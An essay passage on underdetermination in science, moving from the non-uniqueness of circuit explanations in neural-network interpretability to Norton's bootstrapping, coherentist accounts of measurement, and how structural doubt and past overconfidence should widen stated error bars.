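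However, interventions need careful interpretation. In some of Lindsey's experiments, the method held part of the network fixed, which guaranteed that certain effects would match the prediction. The researchers therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's final answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that a network's responses to interventions can match an algorithm's predictions exactly without showing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Such a result is weaker than what Sternberg wanted in psychology, a way to change one process while leaving the other alone.

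A more radical response is to stop looking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists don't have to choose between them. If two explanations of a network both predict its outputs and let engineers control it, perhaps either is acceptable.

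This is reasonable when the explanations agree about everything that matters to the user. Unlike the two versions of mechanics, which agree in every possible case, two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs that someone has tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states that success on a test supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. A useful explanation is enough for engineers who want to correct a model's arithmetic. But some researchers have hoped to show that a model will never lie, which would require knowing that no other mechanism could take over in an unfamiliar situation.

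### Do the problems persist in language models?

The networks that Méloux and colleagues enumerated were tiny. Research from 2026 suggests that the problem also occurs in models with a richer task to learn, although the results depend on what the researchers compare.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Changing the inputs while keeping the task the same led to circuits with different parts, but this non-uniqueness was harmless because researchers could swap one circuit for another without changing what it did. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, such as how to measure a circuit's accuracy, and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable.

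The two papers varied different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Together they suggest that researchers cannot assume two circuits are equivalent just because both passed a test, and have to swap them to find out.

The model's confidence seems to matter too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of units that an ordinary study would report as responsible for an answer, and tested every subset of each group. In three families of language models, alternative groups that could produce the answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. This is more encouraging than the results for XOR, but the search covered only the subsets of one reported group, so it could not have found an alternative elsewhere in the network.

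A circuit can also depend on the size of the components the researcher studies. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are similar across different examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks, so they give little information about any one task. Circuits made of individual units are specific to a task but change from one example to the next. If this holds generally, the best unit of description may be some intermediate size that is not yet known.

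A model may also use several mechanisms for one task, but researchers usually choose a set of similar questions and look for one circuit that handles them all. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that a model may process questions of the same type in different ways, and that a single circuit mixing these mechanisms can score about as well as separate circuits. Psychologists make the same mistake when they average the response times of people who do a task in different ways. The paper proposes sorting the examples by how the model processes them before looking for circuits. It treats the resulting groups as hypotheses to test, which seems wise because the sorting also relies on assumptions.

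The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most current methods explain how a model produces one particular *token*, a word or part of a word. A model's answer to a difficult question may run to thousands of tokens. The survey adds that an analysis can correctly identify one route to an answer but miss others that contribute to it.

### How networks differ from planets and rock

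*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) compares mechanistic interpretability to the way scientists study physical systems. Interpretability researchers have some large advantages over those scientists. They can copy a network, record every activation without error, delete any part and run the same input again while keeping everything else the same. An astronomer cannot remove Jupiter to see what happens to Saturn, a geophysicist cannot take a reading inside Earth's core, and no experiment on a person or a planet can guarantee that nothing else changes.

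Researchers who study neural networks can also run controls that are impossible in other fields. Paulo and Belrose repeated their analysis from nine starting points, whereas astronomers had only one solar system to study. Sutter and colleagues applied their method to models that had learned nothing, which is like testing a method for finding the Earth's core on a planet known to have none. This control showed that the method found the algorithm whether or not it was there.

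But seismologists knew from the theory of elasticity which kinds of wave to expect, even when they misidentified one, as Oldham did. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory of which parts a network should have. Lindsey and colleagues call their field "pre-paradigmatic" and admit that their idea of a feature is still fuzzy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as largely qualitative and more dependent on human judgement than on simple laws.

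In one sense a network does have a complete theory, because its weights and the rules of arithmetic determine every output exactly. But this theory is as long as the network. It would predict the answer to 36 + 59 through billions of multiplications, without any reference to last digits. Unlike geophysicists, who knew the physical laws and had to find the Earth's structure, interpretability researchers already have the network's full structure and are looking for a shorter description of it.

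This changes what underdetermination means. The density at the centre of the Earth has a true value even if no one can find it, but a network may not have one true list of features, and there may be no fact about whether a small network adds by the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Experiments that alter the network can decide between two descriptions of it, unless both imply the same result for every possible alteration. In that case, no hidden property is left to measure, and the choice between the descriptions is a matter of convenience.

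More computing power will help with the first kind of disagreement but may not be enough. Edmonds, in *Understanding observed complex systems*, argues from simple models that working out a process from its results is infeasible in general, unless the process has special properties that make it easier. Elastic solids have such properties, and the success of linear maps and sparse features on some tasks suggests that trained networks may too. But researchers adopted sparsity and linearity largely because they make the analysis possible, and there is not yet a theory of when a trained network should satisfy these assumptions.

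## How the assumptions are justified, and how doubt about them should lower confidence

Every indirect measurement needs an enabling assumption, and scientists often defend the assumption by pointing to the results it gives. A critic can turn this habit into an argument against indirect measurement in general:

1. The result depends on the assumption.
2. The only support for the assumption comes from results of that kind.
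3. Two claims whose only support is each other have no support.

Therefore, neither the result nor the assumption has any support.

The argument succeeds against some calculations. The full Moon appears about half a degree across, so its distance is about 115 times its diameter. An astronomer who assumes that the Moon is 1,000 kilometres wide will calculate a distance of 115,000 kilometres. Using that distance to calculate the width gives 1,000 kilometres again, but any other assumed width would have passed the same check. Norton calls this an evidential circle in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*.

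The first premise is true of every enabling assumption by definition, so a defender of indirect measurement has to either reject one of the other two premises or accept the conclusion and deny that it is harmful.

### Using a theory to test itself

Clark Glymour rejects the third premise in his account of *bootstrapping*, which allows scientists to use part of a theory to calculate a hidden quantity and then test the theory by calculating the same quantity another way. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, reduces Glymour's definition to two conditions. The evidence and the theory together must imply an instance of the hypothesis, and different evidence of the same kind, used in the same calculation, must be able to contradict the hypothesis. The Moon calculation fails the second condition because no observed width in degrees could have contradicted the assumed width in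 kilometres.

Norton's example of a test that meets both conditions is Hubble's law, which holds that galaxies recede at a speed proportional to their distance:

v = Hd.

In 1931 Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason published the speeds and apparent brightness of ten groups of galaxies. Norton converts the brightness into distance. Dividing speed by distance gives a value of *H* for each group. The table shows four of the groups, with distances in megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years).

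| Group | Speed (km/s) | Distance | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgo | 890 | 1.82 | 489 |
| Pisces | 4,630 | 6.92 | 669 |
| Coma | 7,500 | 14.45 | 519 |
| Leo | 19,600 | 36.31 | 540 |

Eight of the ten values lie between 477 and 540. The calculation uses Hubble's law only to define *H*. It doesn't require *H* to be the same for Virgo and Leo, so the rough agreement is evidence that speed is proportional to distance. If the astronomers had measured only the distances and used the law to calculate the speeds, *H* would have been constant regardless of the galaxies' actual speeds.

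However, the value of *H* was badly wrong; astronomers now put it at about 70, not 500. The distances depend on Hubble and Humason's assumption that the galaxies they compared gave out the same known amount of light. If the galaxies are really about 50 times as bright as assumed, they are all about seven times as far away, and every value of *H* is about seven times too large, but the values still agree with one another. Bootstrapping could have exposed an error that affected Virgo more than Leo, but not one that affected every distance in the same proportion. For the same reason, it would rule out the lamp dial with uneven steps but neither of the dials with even steps.

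Sometimes the reasoning is more tightly circular. Newton wanted to show that the force holding the Moon in its orbit is ordinary gravity. He calculated that the Moon falls about 15.093 Paris feet towards the Earth in a minute. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if the force weakens with the square of the distance, it is 3,600 (60²) times stronger at the ground. A body there should fall 15.093 feet in one second, and Huygens had measured 15.096 feet using pendulums.

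Newton had to assume that the inverse-square law holds all the way down to the ground, and the success of the test is one of the best reasons to believe that it does. He could also have assumed that the two forces are the same and deduced the inverse-square law from the two falls, so each claim supports the other.

Norton points out that a rival pair of claims passes the same test. In the rival pair, the force on the Moon is equally strong at every height, and gravity is a separate force 3,600 times as strong. This pair fits the measurements just as well. Norton still prefers Newton's pair, partly because Newton derived the 3,600 from the Moon's distance, whereas someone defending the rival has to choose it to match how fast bodies fall on Earth. If bodies fell at a different rate, Newton would have been refuted, but the rival's defender could have chosen a different number. This is a good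 reason to prefer Newton's pair, but it isn't part of Glymour's account, which both pairs satisfy. Bootstrapping identifies tests that a theory could have failed, but it doesn't show how strongly passing them supports the theory.

David Christensen raised a more damaging objection in 1983. Norton illustrates it with a theory that claims that all water expands when it freezes and that all ice melts under pressure. Together these claims imply that a sample of water expands on freezing if and only if its ice melts under pressure. If someone freezes a sample and sees it expand, the theory implies that its ice also melts under pressure. The observation therefore counts as support for the claim about pressure, even though no one has tested any ice under pressure.

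Philosophers have tried to rule out this inference by adding conditions, because it seems like a trick. But in 1849 the engineer James Thomson showed that the laws of thermodynamics require a substance that expands on freezing to melt under pressure, and for someone who knows this, the same inference is sound. Norton concludes that no known formal rule excludes the bad cases without also excluding good ones, and that scientists have to rely on judgement. In this example, the inference depends on whether the link between expansion and melting has independent support.

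### Assumptions as debts

Norton's own account therefore focuses on the second premise. Scientists may adopt an unsupported hypothesis when they can't proceed without it, but they then take on an "inductive debt". They must later find support for the hypothesis that doesn't come from the results it was used to produce.

Norton compares two hypotheses about planetary distances. Ptolemy assumed that the planets' paths are packed without gaps, so that each planet's greatest distance from the Earth is the next one's least. He put the Moon's greatest distance at 64 Earth radii, which made Mercury's least distance 64 as well. Mercury's greatest and least distances were in the ratio 88 to 34, so its greatest distance was 64 × 88/34, or about 166. The same step for Venus gave 1,079, so the Sun's least distance should have been about that too. A separate estimate of the Sun's least distance gave 1,160.

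Ptolemy counted this agreement to within 7 percent as evidence for the packing assumption. The Sun is about 23,500 Earth radii away, so both figures were too small by a factor of about 20. Norton considers the agreement encouraging but not enough to justify the assumption, and no further support ever came.

Copernicus's hypothesis gained better support. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through phases impossible in Ptolemy's system, and Newton's mechanics later explained why the planets go around the Sun. By the time astronomers timed Venus's passage across the Sun in 1769, they had good grounds for the orbital proportions they used to calculate the Sun's distance from those timings.

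An obvious worry is that scientists justify one assumption by relying on another that also needs justification. Newton inferred the inverse-square law from Kepler's rule relating the planets' periods and distances, and textbooks now derive Kepler's rule from the inverse-square law. In *Circularity* (2020), Norton accepts that anyone who traces enough of these relations of support will find circles. He compares the result to an arch, which a mason cannot build just by piling one stone on another.

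The stones of an arch do hold one another up, but so do the claims of a consistent fantasy. Norton has a better argument in the case of Kepler's rule, because deriving it from Newton's mechanics changes it. In the corrected version,

R³ = constant × (S + P) × T²,

where *R* is the planet's average distance from the Sun, *T* its period, *S* the Sun's mass and *P* the planet's. Kepler had left out *P*. Jupiter's mass is about a thousandth of the Sun's, so its period of nearly 12 years should be about two days shorter than Kepler's rule implies. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell reported that astronomers had measured such deviations for Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus. A circle that only returned its starting assumptions could not have predicted them.

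However, Norton's account doesn't say when a provisional assumption must be justified, or how confident anyone should be in the meantime. This gap matters in practice, since astronomers used Ptolemy's distances for more than a thousand years.

### Is success enough?

Miyake justifies an assumption by its success, as when Kepler's corrections to the orbits of the Earth and Mars kept improving each other.

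Applying a version of this procedure to the two lamps shows how much such success proves. The readings were *a* + *b* = 10 and, if the dial doubles the second lamp's light, *a* + 2*b* = 14. If we start with a poor guess of 1 for *b*, the first reading gives 9 for *a*, and the second then gives 2.5 for *b*. The next round gives 7.5 for *a* and 3.25 for *b*, and the one after that gives 6.75 and 3.625. Each estimate improves the other, the residuals shrink, and *b* settles at 4.

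If the dial really multiplies the light by 1.5, the same guess leads to 3.33, 4.89 and 5.93, and *b* settles at 8. In both cases, an experimenter would see the estimates steadily improve each other. This convergence shows that the calculation works, but the value it reaches depends on the assumption about the dial.

Miyake could fairly reply that Kepler and his successors brought in new observations, any of which might have upset the earlier results, rather than just repeating a calculation on the same readings. Smith's account of residuals also requires each newly found cause to have other effects that someone can check. This reply works for assumptions that would have caused trouble if they were false. But success is no evidence for an assumption like the size of the dial's steps, because progress would have been just as smooth if that assumption were false.

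### Thermometers, clocks and coherence

Some philosophers accept the circle and argue that measurement doesn't need a foundation outside it. Isaac (2019) describes and criticises this position, called *coherentism*, in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*.

Hasok Chang's main example is temperature. People first judged heat by touch. They then noticed that fluids expand when things feel hotter, and used this to build instruments that compared temperatures more consistently than their skin did. The readings soon conflicted with the sensations that had justified the instruments. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter but is warmer in summer. To put numbers on the scale, people also had to assume that equal rises of the fluid mean equal rises in temperature. Nobody could test this without a thermometer already known to be right.

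Chang calls the process *epistemic iteration*. Each stage builds on the one before and can correct it, as the instruments corrected the sense of touch. He counts this as progress because the readings become more consistent and precise, but denies that progress means getting closer to the truth.

Eran Tal finds a similar loop in modern timekeeping. The official second is 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular change in a caesium atom at absolute zero. No one can cool an atom to absolute zero, so physicists use a model to correct for the difference. The world's standard time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, calculated afterwards. The clocks that have agreed best with past averages get the most weight. Tal concludes that the stability of standard time can't be divided into a part due to nature and a part due to human decisions.

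Bas van Fraassen draws an empiricist lesson from the same history. He holds that the aim of science is to be right about what people can observe, so scientists can accept a theory and work with it without believing its claims about what they can't observe. He argues that asking whether thermometer readings match the real temperature assumes that someone could inspect nature, theory and instruments separately, which nobody can do. He would concede the critic's conclusion about hidden quantities, because science can succeed without denying it.

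This is consistent, but it does little to help someone choose between two hidden structures. Whether the second lamp gives 4 or 8 makes no difference to any reading taken so far, but it will matter when somebody switches off the first lamp. To predict the reading after that, a person has to decide which structure to rely on.

Isaac accepts the loops that Chang and Tal describe but thinks that measurement still reveals something real. His best evidence is *Avogadro's number*, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan used floating oil drops to measure the charge of one electron, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by it. Other physicists used the radiation from hot bodies and the blue of the sky. These methods gave similar values, even though none of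 them assumes a value in advance. Their agreement can't be independent proof that matter consists of particles, because they all assume that it does.

Isaac adds that numbers are harder to adjust than categories. Astronomers can exclude Pluto by redefining "planet", but no redefinition can change the distance between 6.0 and 6.5. If repeated measurements come closer together, something in the world must be constant. By 2014 physicists knew Avogadro's number to at least nine significant figures. Isaac concludes that successful measurements reveal "fixed points", stable features of the world whose numerical relations still hold even if the theory describing them changes.

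The coherentist can answer that scientists tend to stop looking for errors once their results agree, so agreement may show only that the results have been adjusted to one another. Agreement may also come from a shared mistake. Millikan's value for the electron's charge was repeatable but about 0.6 percent too low, several times his stated error, mainly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

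Isaac is probably right that precise, repeatable numbers depend on how the world is, since mutual adjustment alone could hardly produce nine matching figures by different methods. But his fixed points show only that a stable quantity exists. Only further argument can show that it is the quantity the experimenter wanted. The metal rods treated as simple pendulums also gave a stable number, 14.7, at every length, which reflects something real about swinging rods but isn't the strength of gravity.

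Measurements can also fail to agree, which would be hard to explain if coherence were simply a matter of choice. Ohnesorge (2022), in *The Epistemic Privilege of Measurement*, describes an early dispute over the Earth's shape between people who shared no theory of gravity. Newton calculated that the Earth is flattened at the poles by 1 part in 230. Huygens, who rejected the idea that every particle of matter attracts every other, got 1 part in 578. The Cassinis in Paris distrusted both theories, surveyed the ground, and concluded that the Earth is stretched at the poles by 1 part in 95.

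All three were wrong, since the Earth is flattened by about 1 part in 298. Yet on a voyage from the Cape of Good Hope, pendulum clocks corrected by Huygens's theory gave the ship's longitude to within 5 or 6 miles. Anyone who looked only at that result would have backed a false theory of gravity, but conflicting measurements kept the question open.

### When the first scale shapes all the others

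Coherentism also has an internal problem. If each measure is judged by how well it fits the previous ones, an early choice can become permanent. Thompson (2023), in *Path-Dependence in Measurement*, argues that this has happened with questionnaires about racial discrimination, which concentrate on insults and unfair treatment by individuals and neglect both institutional discrimination and incidents whose cause is ambiguous.

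Psychologists commonly check a new questionnaire by seeing whether its scores correlate with those of accepted ones. Suppose an accepted questionnaire on discrimination perfectly measures exposure to personal insults, which has a correlation of only 0.3 with exposure to institutional discrimination. A perfect measure of institutional discrimination would then have a correlation of only 0.3 with the accepted questionnaire, and would look like a bad measure of discrimination. Researchers who keep refining their scales this way will get closer agreement, but only about one part of the subject.

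Thermometry largely avoided this problem because physicists found many different effects of temperature and could compare instruments that had not been developed from one another. Researchers who study discrimination have fewer such checks. Papale (2024), in *From the philosophy of measurement to the philosophy of classification*, extends coherentism from measurement to classification, where early choices seem at least as likely to persist. Thompson's objection shows that growing agreement between measures is not always progress, though it does not prove that the coherentists have described science wrongly.

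### Making a result useful to people who assume something else

Scientists make a measurement under particular conditions, with particular instruments and corrections, but other people want to use the result elsewhere. In *How uncertainty and underdetermination allow measurement to produce useful results*, Beauchemin and Staley ask why those people should trust the result if they would have made different choices.

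Beauchemin and Staley discuss measuring the width of an object with a caliper. The measurer may correct for the object's temperature, the caliper's temperature, the roughness of the contact or the looseness of the jaws. Each correction takes effort, and the aim of the measurement does not determine which ones to make. They recommend working out how the result would change under different reasonable choices and reporting an interval that covers the differences.

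A steel rod 100 millimetres wide grows by about 0.012 millimetres if it warms by 10 degrees. Reporting its width as 100 ± 0.012 millimetres is useful both to a colleague who would have corrected for this and to one who wouldn't. But the wider interval reduces *sensitivity*, the ability to tell rival claims apart. If two theories predict widths that differ by 0.02 millimetres, the interval may include both. The investigators then know how much uncertainty they have to remove and which correction would remove it.

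This is a sensible account of good laboratory practice, and it explains how people can use a measurement without agreeing on every assumption behind it. Beauchemin and Staley suggest that the interval also serves users whose choices nobody has yet formulated. That is true only if those choices would change the result no more than the ones the investigators tried. Suppose the lamp experimenter assumes that the dial's second mark could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1. The calculated *b* then runs from about 3.6 to 4.4, an interval that looks cautious but doesn't come near 8.

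### Putting structural doubt into the error estimate

The remedy is to include the rival structure explicitly. Suppose that one dial gives *b* = 4 and the other gives *b* = 8, each with a random error of 0.5, and that the experimenter has a *credence* (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The average is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2.

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts. One is the random error within each structure, and the other is how far each structure's answer lies from the average:

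0.5² + 0.7 × (4 − 5.2)² + 0.3 × (8 − 5.2)² = 0.25 + 1.01 + 2.35 = 3.61.

The total standard deviation is therefore 1.9, nearly four times the random error calculated from either structure alone. The table shows what changes this total.

| Credence in b = 4 | Random error | Average | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
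| 0.95 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

Taking about a hundred times as many readings cuts the random error to a tenth but barely reduces the total uncertainty. The total falls by nearly half if the credence in one structure rises from 0.7 to 0.95.

"5.2 ± 1.9" is still a poor way to report the result. Readers would take 5.2 to be the most likely value, but it is unlikely under either structure, and the chance that *b* lies between 5 and 7 is only about 2 percent. The range from 3.3 to 7.1 also leaves out 8, which has a 30 percent chance of being about right. An honest report would give both answers with their credences, and use the single figure only where a later calculation requires one.

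Bayes's rule multiplies the odds between two structures by the ratio of the probabilities they give the observations. If both structures make the readings equally probable, the odds don't change, so the credences must come from something other than the readings. Two people who start with credences of 0.7 and 0.2 in one of the structures will keep them, however many such readings they share.

The credence in each structure has to come from other evidence. The experimenter might test ten dials from the same workshop and find that three have the fault. That would justify a credence of about 0.3 in the second structure, as long as this dial is typical of the ten. Often there is no such record, and the credence is a judgement that other experts may not share. It is then better to report the result for several credences than to include one in the error bar without stating it.

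### Structures nobody has thought of

The calculation gave the two dials a combined credence of 1, which left none for any other possibility. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that leaving none is a serious mistake when scientists evaluate their most basic theories. In the past, they repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted. For example, nobody in 1850 could have assigned a credence to general relativity, because nobody had thought of it yet.

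An experimenter can reserve a credence of, say, 0.1 for "something else" and reduce the other two to 0.63 and 0.27. But an unknown structure predicts no value of *b*, so the overall average and standard deviation are no longer defined. The experimenter can only set limits on the chance that *b* lies in a given range. If the first dial is right, *b* has about a 95 percent chance of lying between 3 and 5. The total chance that *b* lies in that range is therefore at least 0.63 × 0.95, or 60 percent, and at most 70 percent, depending on what the unknown structure would imply.

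Stanford's history doesn't show how much confidence to hold back, because it is about fundamental theories, and a workshop's dials are a more ordinary subject with a longer record. An overlooked structure also doesn't affect every result equally. An unsuspected third lamp with constant light would change the value of *a* but not *b*, because subtracting one reading from the other removes the lamp's contribution. Experimenters can sometimes protect a result in this way against a whole class of unknown causes without having to imagine each one, though they can't protect it against all unknown causes.

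### How more data can make a wrong answer more precise

The statisticians Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the danger of ignoring structural error in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). They used an imaginary "simple machine" that turns effort into work. The investigator's model is a straight line through zero, with the machine's efficiency β as its slope. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output falls below the line.

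Suppose the true efficiency is 0.65 and friction reduces the output to

z = 0.65x / (1 + x/20),

where *x* is the effort. Efforts of 1, 2 and 4 then produce 0.619, 1.182 and 2.167 units of work. The straight line that best fits these three points has a slope of 0.555. If each reading has a random error of 0.01, the standard error of the slope is about 0.002. With a hundred readings at each effort, it falls to about 0.0002, but the slope is still 0.555. The investigator has become ten times as sure of an efficiency that is 15 percent too low.

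In this case the fit gives a warning. At an effort of 1 the line predicts 0.555 and the machine delivers 0.619, a residual more than six times the random error. It shows that the model is wrong, but not what the efficiency is. The slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) give the usual repair, which is to add an unknown curve δ to the model:

z = βx + δ(x) + random error.

For any value of β, some curve δ makes up the difference exactly, so the readings alone no longer determine β. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan treated δ as a flexible random curve. This gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but it recovered the true efficiency only when they also included realistic information about the curve.

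For this machine, such information might be that friction hardly matters at very low effort. The investigator could then concentrate on small values of *x*. At an effort of 0.2, the machine delivers 0.644 units of work per unit of effort, which is already close to 0.65. With some knowledge of friction, a few readings at low effort are more useful than thousands at higher effort.

In this example, an investigator who only needs to predict the output for efforts between 1 and 4 can use the flexible curve and ignore the true efficiency. At an effort of 10, however, the fitted straight line gives an output of 5.5, whereas the machine would deliver 4.3.

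### How good have stated errors been?

Scientists can also check how often earlier error estimates turned out to be too small. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values of fundamental physical constants with later ones. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. Estimating a possible systematic error always involves some personal judgement, and they thought the pattern resembled the overconfidence that psychologists find in other people.

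The "surprise index" is the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 of the old result's stated standard deviations. If the stated errors were right and followed a bell curve, and the new results were much more precise, the index would be about 2 percent. In psychological experiments, people give ranges that they are 98 percent sure contain the true answer, so the index, here the share of true answers outside the ranges, should also be 2 percent, but it is typically between 20 and 45 percent.

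In 1941 the American physicist Raymond Birge reviewed several recent measurements of the speed of light that agreed well with one another, and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true figure is 299,792, so his error was four times his stated uncertainty. The statistician William Youden found a worse record for the distance from the Earth to the Sun. He listed fifteen estimates made between 1895 and 1961, and each new one lay outside the range given by the one before.

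One response is to widen new error estimates by the factor that past estimates needed. If 20 percent of later values had fallen more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the earlier ones, multiplying the stated errors by about 1.8 would have made a bell curve fit that figure. This is better than using the stated errors unchanged, but it treats every measurement alike. Most may need no correction, while a few rest on a false assumption and need a much larger one. The historical record gives the average size of the problem, but identifying the affected measurements still requires testing their assumptions one by one.
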